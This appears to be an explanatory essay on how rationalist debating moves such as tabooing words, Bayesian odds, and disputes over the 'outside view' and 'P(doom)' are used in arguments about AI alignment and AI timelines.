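# How rationalist argument techniques are used in AI alignment debates

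## The essays and the moves they teach

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers, company staff and interested outsiders disagree about how hard the problem is and what happens if it isn't solved, and much of their informal argument takes place on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many regulars there learned to argue from one body of blog essays. They ask one another and outsiders to restate a claim without its key word, or to say what observation would count against it, and they have names for these requests.

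Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, wrote most of the essays. According to *Rationality*, a reader's abridgement of them, he posted daily for two years on Overcoming Bias, a group blog founded by the economist Robin Hanson, and later on LessWrong. The posts date from 2006 to 2009, and readers call them the Sequences. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, he spun LessWrong off from the blog in 2009, and within a few years Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was among its top writers. Alexander added moves such as the complaint about an "isolated demand for rigor", a standard of proof that someone applies to an opponent's claim but not to comparable claims he accepts. Yudkowsky's later posts on debate added the "conversation halter", an argument meant to end the debate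 rather than add to it. The Sequences, those later posts and Alexander's essays make up the canon.

People in this circle call themselves rationalists, but their use of the word has little to do with Descartes. Yudkowsky counts empiricism among the rationalist virtues, and most of his moves bring an argument back to what someone would observe.

### Banning the word

In Hasbro's party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to guess a word without saying it or five related words. *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes baseball under those rules as a group conflict in which people whack a thrown spheroid with a wooden cylinder and run between four safe positions. The description is clumsy, but someone who had never heard of baseball would learn something from it.

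He then applies the game to an old riddle. Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it does not. Yudkowsky has them drop the word "sound" and state the test each was using for it. Albert's test is whether the event generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry's is whether it generates auditory experiences. Both can agree that the falling tree passes the first test and fails the second. If they disagree about "acoustic vibrations", they can ban that phrase too and talk about pressure waves in a material medium, and if necessary replace "wave" with the wave equation.

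The exercise can also reveal disagreement between people who thought they agreed. Suppose Albert and Barry both call Socrates "human", but Albert means someone who will die after drinking hemlock and Barry means someone who will not. Yudkowsky suspected that talk about AI was full of such false agreement. He wrote that if you ask futurists whether we will have "Artificial Intelligence" in thirty years, at least half will say yes and seem to agree. If they have to describe what they expect to see without that term, or words like "computers" and "think", they may turn out to disagree a good deal. He reported no experiment to support this guess, though he could point to 71 definitions of "intelligence" compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg.

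Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than "define your terms". Someone in philosophical difficulties should first try to think without the troublesome word, its short synonyms or a newly coined replacement, and describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead. Anyone applying this to free will must also give up "choose", "decide" and "responsible". Yudkowsky admits that this takes more effort than defining terms.

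Failing the exercise does not show that a word is empty. Few people could explain what makes a remark funny without "funny", "joke" or "laugh", yet they still find some remarks funny. Failure shows that the task is hard, but it is weak evidence about whether the word refers to anything. Yudkowsky was not always this cautious. In the same essay he suggests banning "God" and "faith" in talk about religion, expects that most people will then have no answer, and attributes this to their mostly professing belief rather than holding it. He may be right about some believers, but their lack of an answer is not enough to establish it.

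### What a belief forbids

Banning the word "sound" shows that Albert and Barry use different tests for it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Making beliefs pay rent (in anticipated experiences)*, had already addressed the separate question of whether they disagree about anything in the world. If the two walked into the forest after the tree fell, they would expect to find it lying the same way. They would also predict the same playback from a recorder left beside the tree, and the same trace from an electroencephalograph attached to any brain in the world. They can make this comparison without a recorder, by saying what they would expect to hear on it.

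Yudkowsky's essay "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" argues that a belief should tell its holder what to expect and, better still, what not to expect. Belief in phlogiston, the substance that early chemists held responsible for fire, fails this test. Chemists used it to explain fires they had already seen, but it gave them no advance predictions, so no fire could count against it. Yudkowsky also invents an English professor who teaches that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional", as shown by his "alienated resublimation", which is a trait of retropositional writers. A student could pass a quiz on this and still have no idea what to expect in the books. Yudkowsky calls beliefs that connect only to each other "floating".

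*Making Beliefs Pay Rent* allows beliefs about things nobody sees, as long as they help predict what someone will observe. Its example is a bowling ball dropped from a tall building beside a clock. To predict when the crash will come, one needs the beliefs that gravity is 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres high. Neither is a sensation, but together they put the crash about five seconds after the release. Belief in atoms is allowed for the same reason. A critic who demands a separate observation for every step in an argument is therefore asking for more than the essay requires.

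Yudkowsky gave no rule about how soon the observation has to come, so a belief about an event thirty years away can rule out many outcomes and still be impossible to check for decades. He did say that people in an argument should always keep in mind which difference of anticipation they are arguing about, because if they can't find one, they are probably arguing about labels. The organisers of a LessWrong meetup on *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* called it one of the most used lessons in the Sequences, and planned an evening where people would practise by stating beliefs they held and saying what experiences those beliefs led them to anticipate.

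### The map, and the question that will not go away

Both moves rely on the distinction between a description and the thing described. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American philosopher, summed it up as "the map is not the territory", and Yudkowsky (2012), in *Skill: The Map is Not the Territory*, recalls absorbing it at a rather young age from A. E. van Vogt's science fiction. LessWrong's wiki entry *Map and Territory* illustrates the mistake of confusing the two with a person who assumes that every neighbourhood is as safe or unsafe as the one he grew up in. A subtler version, which rationalists call the mind projection fallacy, is to take a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world. Uncertainty is the standard example, and Yudkowsky titled a March 2008 essay *Probability is in the Mind*. A coin that has landed under a cup is already heads or tails, and the fifty per cent probability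 describes the uncertainty of someone who has not looked.

Albert and Barry could accept all of this, agree that they anticipate the same things, and still feel a nagging wish to know whether the tree *really* made a sound. Yudkowsky addresses that feeling in *Dissolving the Question* (2008), using free will as his main case. He writes that some philosophers argue that we do or don't have free will, and more careful ones define the term precisely before arguing either way. Others conclude that the notion contradicts itself or has no testable consequences. He thinks this last group may well be correct but still has work to do, because a refutation does not explain why people go on feeling that they have free will. He therefore asks what is going on in the head of someone who believes in free will if there is no such thing.

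An answer has to show how the feeling behind a question arises. Yudkowsky makes up a bad answer about free will, in which hunter-gatherers who believed in it were more cheerful and so had more children. He calls this completely bogus, but even if it were true, it would explain only why brains might produce an illusion of free will, not how they do. He gives a better sketch for the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it. He describes a small neural network with units around the edge for observable properties and a central unit for the category. Once every edge unit has its value, there is nothing left to find out, but the central unit may still be undecided, and he proposes that this feels like an open question from the inside. He offers the network as a metaphor and says that real neurobiology is surely far more complex.

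Yudkowsky then asks the reader, as homework, to write out step by step the mental process that would generate the whole argument about free will. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun Dissolving the Question*, one reader started from the idea that people carry a rough model of themselves, which gives several answers to "what will I do?" because it lacks data. Dissolving a question is different from answering "no" to it, and Yudkowsky still holds that people make choices. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he writes that physics underlies our decisions and includes them, and "does not explain them away".

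Yudkowsky says that a question is dissolved only when nothing of it remains, and that even a vague dissatisfaction or a sense of having fallen for fast talk should count as a warning. He adds that people can believe they have dissolved a question when they have merely refuted something. This makes it awkward to tell an opponent that a question has been dissolved, because if the opponent has followed the explanation and still feels the pull of the question, the explanation is unfinished by Yudkowsky's own test.

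### Odds

Suppose two people do find a difference in what they expect, and then one of the expected things happens. How far should it move them? Rationalists answer with Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, writes it in odds form, for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence e:

P(H₁)/P(H₂) × P(e | H₁)/P(e | H₂) = P(H₁ | e)/P(H₂ | e)

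The first fraction is the prior odds, how much more probable H₁ was than H₂ before the evidence came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, how much more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, the odds after the evidence.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a patient who may be ill. Her population has one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of illness are 1 : 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, which makes the likelihood ratio 3 : 1. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3 : 4, a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be well than ill. Counting patients gives the same odds. Of 100 such patients, 20 are sick, of whom 18 test positive, and 80 are healthy, of whom 24 test positive.

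Writing the rule this way separates disagreements about the prior from disagreements about the evidence. A second doctor might think the disease much rarer and start from odds of 1 : 40. The same result takes her to 3 : 40. The doctors end far apart, but the test has multiplied both their odds by three, so they disagree only about the prior. If they disagreed about how often healthy people test positive, they would be disagreeing about the evidence. The strength of a positive result depends only on the ratio between the rates at which sick and healthy people test positive, as the worked examples in Arbital's *Bayes' rule* show. A test that picked up 9% of the sick and 3% of the healthy would be nearly useless for screening, but a positive result would also multiply the odds by three.

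The rule also explains what was wrong with phlogiston. A theory that fits every outcome equally well has to spread its probability thinly over all of them, so it becomes less probable relative to any rival that correctly predicts the outcome.

People outside the rationalist community use this arithmetic too. Myriam Hunink teaches the same formula in a Harvard video, using the example of patients who may have Lyme disease after a tick bite. Rationalists tend to apply it to disputes where nobody has run a trial and both numbers are judgments. In those disputes, two people can still use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to determine which of their numbers are accurate.

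### The objection that fits everything

Yudkowsky once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He then realised who he was talking to and quickly added that she must apply this skepticism evenhandedly, including to herself. She replied that it was great and she was going to use it all the time.

In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases, his own subject, can give people more ways to attack arguments they dislike. He draws on Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), which confirmed six predictions about how people handle political arguments. People with strong views spent more time and effort attacking contrary arguments than supporting ones, and an apparently balanced set of arguments left them further apart than before. Politically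 knowledgeable people were more prone to this because they knew more that they could use against opposing arguments.

Yudkowsky describes an acquaintance who learned about overconfidence, declared that one cannot trust experts, and then made an elaborate and shaky extrapolation of his own. Yudkowsky told him about people who use their intelligence to defeat arguments they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a "sophisticated arguer" without naming a flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky called what the man had picked up "yet another Fully General Counterargument". He now tries never to mention overconfidence to an audience without first warning them about motivated skepticism.

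The phrase began as a name for an all-purpose accusation of bias, but it soon covered more. LessWrong's *Fully General Counterargument* defines it as an argument that can discount any conclusion the arguer does not like, and keeps "you're just saying that because you're exhibiting X bias" as an example. One can test an objection by applying it to a different conclusion. If it works equally well without changing a word, it had no bearing on the original. Its likelihood ratio is one, since the objector would have said the same thing whether the claim was true or false.

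However, a general objection can be correct. If experts who feel 99% sure are right 70% of the time, that is a reason to discount all confident experts, as well as one's own confident replies to them. The acquaintance was wrong to apply the objection only where it suited him. Someone who calls an objection fully general therefore still has to show that the objector exempts his own beliefs or that the objection ignores the details of the case.

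People who skip that step get into a regress. A commenter on the LessWrong post *List of Fully General Counterarguments* described being told that he was just repeating the other side's talking points. He replied that this was a fully general counterargument. The other person sent him a link to the post and suggested that his reply was probably one too. By the end, they were no longer discussing the original topic.

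### From essays to house rules

The moves quickly became reference entries. By June 2009 Vladimir Nesov was editing LessWrong's wiki page on "Rationalist Taboo". *Rationalist Taboo*, whose current text is by Nesov, TheAncientGeek and Maxwell, describes the move as "a technique for fighting muddles in discussions". It compares the technique with the philosophers' practice of "unpacking", which requires one to expand a doubtful term into its component concepts instead of swapping in a synonym. The Alignment Forum has a page on *Fully-General Counterargument*, so people who come for alignment research can find the same vocabulary there. A debater can now ask an opponent to "taboo" a word and link to the page instead of explaining the term.

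Duncan Sabien later wrote a list of norms, *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, so that people could link to it, and Rob Bensinger responded with his own version, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). Several of Bensinger's ten norms restate advice from the earlier essays as instructions. Under "Reducibility" he tells people to taboo their words and, as a corollary, to put rough numbers on their uncertainty. Under "Alternative-Minding" he tells them to ask what Bayesian evidence they have against other hypotheses. Under "Reality-Minding" he wants them to flag ways of testing an assertion, and to reward bets and pre-registered predictions. He also asks them to focus on "cruxes", the points on which a change of mind would change their view of the whole question. The first norm is to avoid winning by "symmetric weapons", tools that, like fully general counterarguments, work about as well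 whether the person using them is right or wrong.

Bensinger said that his list probably would not match other people's idea of the basics. Two weeks later Zack M. Davis disagreed with it in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023). Physics explains why any motor works, he argued, and nobody sells a distinct "physicist" kind. In the same way, the laws of probability explain why some ways of arguing reach the truth, and a list of manners is not the same as those laws. He could connect most of Bensinger's norms to the underlying principles, but not "Goodwill", the advice to prefer carrots to sticks and forgiveness to punishment, which struck him as a recipe for pleasant conversation. He also worried that a cooperative style might let through errors that a hostile debater would have every incentive to catch. He quoted Yudkowsky lamenting that readers of the Sequences had mostly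 come away with "a vague spirit of how to reason and argue" instead of the principles he was pointing to.

A later LessWrong reviewer reasonably rejected Davis's analogy, because people who care about truth may want rules of thumb suited to that aim, just as boat builders and physicists want different books about motors, but agreed with him about goodwill. Davis's worry is more useful for reading alignment debates, because a person can pick up the spirit without the principles and sound much the same. "Taboo that word" may come from someone who wants to know what the other person expects to happen, or from someone who wants them to stop using the word. "What does that predict?" may be a request for a forecast or a way of implying that there isn't one.

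A bystander can't tell from the wording of a move whether it clarified the dispute, but can often tell from what happened next. If Albert and Barry can each say afterwards what the other would expect to find on the recorder, the move has worked, even if neither is persuaded. Any use of these moves in an alignment dispute can therefore be judged by whether it exposed a difference that somebody could check or only supplied a label for the opponent.

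## “Outside view”: a phrase some wanted banned, 2010 to 2026

Rationalists have also tried to ban one of their own phrases, "outside view." To take the outside view is to ignore what is special about a question, find similar past cases, and forecast from how they turned out. Forecasters call the set of past cases a reference class, and the method reference class forecasting. An "inside view" is a forecast based on the details of the case itself. Both phrases come up often in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive and what will follow, and people have complained since at least 2010 that "outside view" is used to end those arguments.

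### Homework and Christmas shopping

Much of the outside view's good reputation comes from experiments about ordinary deadlines, two of which Yudkowsky (2010) retells in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people asked to plan their Christmas shopping in detail, down to the place, time and method, expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. People asked only when they would finish expected, on average, to be done four days before. Both groups finished an average of three days before Christmas, so the detailed planners made the worse forecast. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so relying on their own experience would have given them an accurate forecast.

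Yudkowsky accepts these results. He explains them with the example of a student who planned to finish three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. The student now plans to finish the next one eight days early. Anyone who knows the record can predict one day early, and can reasonably keep that prediction when the student explains why this time will be different. The new assignment is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, and the student presumably has the same habits. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

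A commenter on the post described the outside view as Bayesian reasoning that deliberately ignores some evidence, to make up for flaws in human judgement. On that account, the method helps only where people judge better without the ignored evidence. The experimenters showed this for shopping and homework, but nobody had shown it for arguments about AI.

### Reference class tennis

A LessWrong user called taw had applied the method to the Singularity. Yudkowsky usually uses that term to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it. taw classed belief in the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". He said beliefs in this class had a success rate of zero and thought this was enough to dismiss belief in the Singularity.

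The zero success rate depends on what one counts. Some readers objected that a new world did arrive with the Industrial Revolution. Another reader classed taw's skepticism with beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave those a success rate of zero too. Predictions of human extinction are especially poor data because nobody would be around to record a success, so their recorded success rate would be zero however large the risk had been.

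People still draw up lists like taw's. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which many people expected to destroy civilisation, and ends with AI. Its author grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately, and uses the list to ask why such predictions are so popular. This is easier to defend than taw's argument. If the public always expects technology to end civilisation, widespread fear of AI is weak evidence about AI, but the arguments behind that fear are unaffected.

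The economist Robin Hanson got a very different forecast from a different reference class, the rare moments when something began to grow much faster than anything before it. As Yudkowsky reports the figures, animal brains appeared around 550 million BC and doubled in size every 34 million years. Human hunters appeared around 2 million BC, and their population doubled every 230,000 years. Farmers appeared around 4700 BC and doubled every 860 years. The economy began doubling every 58 years around 1730 and now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated to a next mode of growth with a doubling time of one to two weeks.

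People who accept Hanson's reference class can still get different answers from it, depending on how they extend the series. If we use industry's present growth rate, each growth mode after the first doubled between 57 and 267 times as fast as the one before. Applying those factors to industry's doubling time of 15 years gives a doubling time of about three to fourteen weeks for the next mode, which is several times slower than Hanson's figure but still extremely fast.

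Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. If he had to play, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. That class suggests that anyone who expects things to carry on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative". He did not offer this as a good argument, because people can tell which class was right only after the event they wanted to forecast. If one AI rapidly improves itself and outpaces everyone, as he expected, people will say afterwards that it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, as Hanson expected, they will say it was like farming. If nothing happens, they will say it was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

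Yudkowsky and Hanson had already had this argument on a mailing list five years earlier. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. The method needs past cases that are nearly independent draws from a single unchanging source, and he thought there were none. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't require such a strict condition. He proposed collecting the cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, then counting how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he chose this class, and asked why he didn't use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". He added that nobody kept a list of the cases, so whoever collected them would tend to remember the ones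 that suited their thesis.

Yudkowsky was right that this is a danger, but there are ways to reduce it. Two people who disagree could choose a source of old predictions and a rule for which ones to include before either looked at the outcomes. Yudkowsky's standard was that you should be able to read a statistical paper, or ask an expert, and learn what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. Hanson was in effect proposing to produce such a paper.

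In 2010 Yudkowsky recommended dropping the labels and looking at which evidence supports which claim. The evidence for the outside view comes from records about homework. Those records don't show that Hanson's four growth rates are the relevant facts about self-improving AI, or that thinking about how such an AI would work will make the forecast worse. This is a sound objection to using the homework studies to lend credibility to those claims, but it doesn't show that reasoning about mechanisms does well on such distant questions. Yudkowsky claimed only "weak, vague predictions" for his own method.

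### Whether anyone was stopping the conversation

Yudkowsky also objected to people using the phrase as a conversation halter, which he compared to a stop sign with an implied penalty for carrying on. He accepted that stopping is sometimes justified, as when a replicated series of experiments squarely settles the question or an opponent is defending an improbable idea with no positive evidence. He thought a person who has merely run out of time should say so.

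He thought Hanson's June 2008 post on growth modes carried such a penalty. Hanson had written that people take inside views partly to show off what they know, and that readers should expect to hear "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Hanson also reminded readers of the investors who thought the old rules did not apply to dotcom companies. Used this way, the warning is close to a fully general counterargument, because a reader who explains how AI differs from farming has done what Hanson predicted, whether the explanation is good or bad.

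Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair. He had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments about the Singularity, had done much more than project a trend from past jumps, and had continued long after June 2008. He also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, with outside views using abstractions based on surface features that are widely known to be useful, and inside views using more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He had mainly criticized Yudkowsky's abstractions as poorly suited to the question. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually did not halt conversations, but maintained that the 2008 post had, and that taw had done it more blatantly. He asked how anyone could continue after being told that the other person's abstractions were closer to the surface and therefore better.

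Another commenter distinguished trying to halt a conversation from predicting that a certain kind of evidence will probably be weak. If Hanson thought arguments about the insides of an AI were poorly grounded, he could say that he did not expect them to move him much. Saying so would even help Yudkowsky, since he would learn which arguments were more likely to work. Hanson clarified that he had warned against relying too much on the inside view, not against exploring it. Yudkowsky thought this little better, because people could then discuss his arguments but would lose prestige if they took them seriously. The commenter answered that calling someone's evidence weak always lowers their standing a little, and that this can't be a reason to forbid it.

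The commenter was right about Hanson, who went on arguing and asked Yudkowsky to say what details the terms "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why it was reasonable to leave them out, and how other people had fared when they relied on those terms. Yudkowsky said he had no problem with the point put that way. taw's version is harder to defend, because he had treated membership of the class as sufficient grounds for dismissal.

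The same thread has an example of how to get past the labels. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether any aliens within radio range would be peaceful. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was the record of previous contacts. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate from a trend in that record, in which contact becomes more peaceful as technology advances, and expect extremely peaceful aliens. He had also pointed out that most stars do not seem to have been eaten, and Hanson agreed that this "weakly" suggested that aliens don't eat stars. Another participant then asked Hanson for his likelihood ratio, meaning how probable it was that we would see stars being eaten if there were star-eating aliens in range, and how probable if there were not. Someone else suggested 0.99 and 0.01, which would make intact stars strong evidence against such aliens. The participants could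 then disagree about those numbers without deciding whether to call the argument an outside view.

### Kokotajlo's two lists

The phrase remained popular. After writing a long summary of *Superforecasting*, a book on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research into prediction, Daniel Kokotajlo urged people to use the outside view far more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended that they permanently stop using the phrase, along with "inside view". He begins with someone telling him that nobody has ever seen the takeoff of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, so any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to look at.

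From what he called a "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people were doing when they said they were taking the outside view. Some were using a reference class, extending a trend such as growth in world output, or averaging several methods by intuition, which he called "foxy aggregation". Others were correcting for a bias they suspected in themselves or their community, deferring to surveys, markets or conventional wisdom, or reacting to how strange a claim sounded. Others meant that a claim seemed improbable to begin with, even if the low starting probability came from raw intuition.

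The inside-view list was just as mixed. It included having a detailed causal model, having any model at all, deferring to a few trusted people, drawing on expertise in a subject, and imagining the future in detail and going with one's intuition. It also included extending a trend, provided the speaker argued for that particular trend.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines was on both lists. Kokotajlo explains that it can count as an inside view compared with a simple extrapolation of economic output, and as an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The label depended on what the speaker was comparing the model with, so a listener would learn little about the model from the label alone.

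In the paper that gave rationalists the term, the outside view meant using "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar". Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20% of current uses involved reference classes, which anyone could test by sampling uses of the phrase from LessWrong's archive. His more serious complaint was that the good reputation of reference classes had passed to the other things people called the outside view. For example, someone might say that people are biased towards expecting AI soon, so on the outside view he should push his own date back. But he is using intuition to decide how far to push it, and ignoring biases in the other direction. The research had shown that people can correct for bias by using reference classes, and he has not consulted any.

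Kokotajlo didn't oppose any of the methods, and thought even the "anti-weirdness heuristic", his name for the reaction to strangeness, had its uses. He asked people to name the method they were using, and gave them terms for doing so. Many of the terms come from his two lists, such as deference, trend extrapolation and the anti-weirdness heuristic. Others let a speaker admit that an opinion rests on intuition, or that a number is a "wild guess". He listed analogy and reference class forecasting separately because Yudkowsky had pointed out that people often call an analogy a reference class when it has too few cases, or cases that aren't similar enough.

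### One sentence, three translations

Suppose someone says that "on the outside view, AGI is far off".

He may mean that the best reference classes for AGI make it seem far away. If so, he has to name a class and count its members. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he takes fifty technologies that researchers once announced as goals and finds that five arrived within thirty years. He then has to start from an estimate of about 10% for AGI over a similar period, and raise it if a listener finds successes he missed. He also has to maintain that AGI resembles the fifty about as closely as they resemble one another, because otherwise he is only drawing an analogy.

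He may instead mean that he is deferring to the markets. Then he has to believe that prices imply a late arrival and that investors have thought about the question, and he has to change his mind when prices change. He can't count his own opinion as further support for the market's, since he got it from there. Arguing with him about how AI systems work would be pointless, so a critic has to persuade him that the market is a bad guide to this question.

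Or he may mean that AGI sounds like science fiction, which triggers his anti-weirdness heuristic. That commits him only to the claim that things that sound this strange to him usually turn out to be false. This is a reason to doubt a forecast that AGI is near, but it is equally a reason to doubt a detailed story about AGI arriving in 2100, so it does not show that AGI is far off. His reason will also weaken as he gets used to the idea, even if he learns nothing new about the technology.

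The translations show where the speaker's confidence comes from and what sort of reply could change it. They do less than the original exercise in *Taboo Your Words*, in which Yudkowsky told people to describe what they expected to observe, because they leave "AGI" and "far off" in the sentence. Two people who both defer to markets might mean different things by AGI, or disagree by thirty years about what counts as far off, and nothing on Kokotajlo's list would reveal this.

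### A ban or a pause

One reviewer on LessWrong praised the post's examples but disagreed with its main recommendation. The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful and thought many of the listed uses were perfectly valid. They argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but those concepts are still worth having. They especially disliked the word "permanently", because they saw tabooing a word as a way to recall why one formed the concept and to see whether breaking it down helps, and "the point is not to stop using a word". They added that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan, and that in the cases they could remember it had not tended to be good for the conversation. They would have advised people to think about what they mean before saying "outside view", and to ask others what they mean by it.

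The reviewer was right about the original exercise. Albert and Barry stop saying "sound" only until they have sorted out their disagreement, and can then use the word again. One of taw's readers had made a similar proposal, that people taboo "outside" and "inside" during that discussion. But the reviewer also admitted that a term can be misused so badly that it does more harm than good in communication. Kokotajlo was claiming this about "outside view", so they disagreed about the facts as well as the purpose of the exercise.

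In his reply, Kokotajlo called the milder advice "very sensible" but stood by his own version, and thought the crux was what happens in practice. Some people had told him that the slogan helped their conversations, while the reviewer said it harmed them. He asked for examples and suggested that ideally someone would poll the community. Another commenter had never seen anyone use the slogan. Both sides relied on memory, and neither cited a conversation that others could inspect.

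Some readers agreed with much of the post but kept using the terms. One said it matched their sense that calling Hanson's growth modes an "outside view" overstated the strength of the argument. They still saw a real difference between the two lists, with methods for finding patterns on the outside list and methods for examining mechanisms on the inside list. For this reader, neither label implied that a method was good or scientific. The terms do little harm when used this way, but a listener can't tell whether a speaker is using them like this.

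Another defender gave Kokotajlo a case in which the outside view had been useful. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the human brain. The defender noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had called AI insect-like in 1990, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it had reached roughly that level in the 1970s. Clever people had apparently formed the same impression of very different machines, which is a reason to distrust it. Someone else replied that Bostrom's remark read like a quip and that "insect-level" often just meant "pretty dumb". The defender accepted that this might be so and considered asking Bostrom. Both were now checking whether particular cases belonged in the reference class, as people who argue from one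 should.

The defender and Kokotajlo also summarized each other's positions, and both accepted the summaries as roughly correct. They still disagreed about banning the phrase. Kokotajlo thought his past conversations would have gone better without it, while the defender had not found the confusion much of a problem.

### The same complaint about "P(doom)"

In June 2026 the LessWrong post *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme* criticized another expression, "P(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The post links to Kokotajlo's post and makes a similar complaint, that people use the expression without noticing that they mean different things by it. The author had met people who thought AI might well kill 99.999% of humans, but who put their P(doom) at about zero because a few thousand would be kept alive. Some people also have the next five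 or ten years in mind, and others the whole century.

Yet the author kept the vocabulary that Kokotajlo wanted to retire. The post contrasts "gearsy inside-views", which come from one's own detailed reasoning, with "all-things-considered outside-views", which also allow for one's ignorance and for what other people think. To show why this matters, the author imagines people guessing the number of beans in a jar. The first writes 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the first guess, and writes 3,000 instead. The change may improve the expert's own guess, but the two written guesses now average 2,000, while the two separate opinions would have averaged 3,000, so the first guess gets three-quarters of the weight. Anyone averaging people's views on AI should therefore ask for the unadjusted ones. The author's unadjusted probability that superintelligence goes badly is in a sense 100%,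 because they can't tell a concrete story in which it goes well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough. Their adjusted probability is a lot lower.

A reader objected that the post made an outside view sound like just an aggregate of other people's opinions. This reader arrived at an outside view by weighing reference classes, such as humans meeting Neanderthals, or the first governments to train a standing army and hope it would not stage a coup. The author agreed that the phrase covers more than other people's opinions and admitted to "being a bit sloppy". Kokotajlo had already suggested calling the unadjusted number an "independent impression", meaning what one would think if one weren't deferring to anyone. If the author had used that term, and "after deferring to others" for the adjusted number, the reader would have had nothing to correct. This is only one exchange, but the misunderstanding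 was the kind Kokotajlo had described.

The author would rather hear what changed someone's mind than hear their final number. A character called Gloomer starts with odds of 99 : 1 in favour of extinction, purely because of his temperament. He learns of a promising alignment technique and moves to 9 : 1. His P(doom) is still 90%, which could be mistaken for simple despair, even though he has found evidence that favours survival by 11 : 1. Someone who began at even odds and gave that evidence the same weight would end up at about 8%.

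The host of *Doom Debates*, a show that asks its guests for their P(doom), defended the question in the comments. More than a third of the guests give answers outside the range from 10% to 90%, or object to giving a number at all. The host thought that a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had answered more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. *In partial defence of p(doom)* also treats the number as a way to find a disagreement worth exploring, though its author doesn't think it very useful between two people who know the basic arguments. That is a reasonable use, but the same author takes an answer below 1% from someone working at an AI company as a sign that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". A questioner who has decided this in advance is unlikely to find out whether the person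 has a good objection.

A commenter on an earlier post, *Taboo P(doom)*, came closer to Yudkowsky's original exercise by separating two outcomes that "doom" might refer to. In one, all known intelligence and consciousness disappear, perhaps for good. In the other, humans die out but conscious machines spread through the universe. A person might give the two very different probabilities and care about them very differently. Someone in the thread said this was more like "Taboo Doom".

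According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the term P(doom) had suddenly become mainstream by October 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such numbers. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of stated sizes, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Harford thinks it helps to include the smaller losses, because people can observe them and might learn something from them about the larger ones. If enough small losses occur, forecasters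 will have the kind of repeated cases that Yudkowsky found missing in 2005, but they will still have to argue about whether an accident that kills a thousand people belongs in the same class of events as one that kills everybody.

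## Dissolving confused questions as a research programme at MIRI

Yudkowsky set free will as homework so that readers would clear up the puzzle for themselves, and at MIRI the same exercise became a line of research. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion" in *2018 Update*. He wrote the post with several colleagues to explain why an institute worried about dangerous AI spent so much time on basic concepts and so little on the AI systems people were building.

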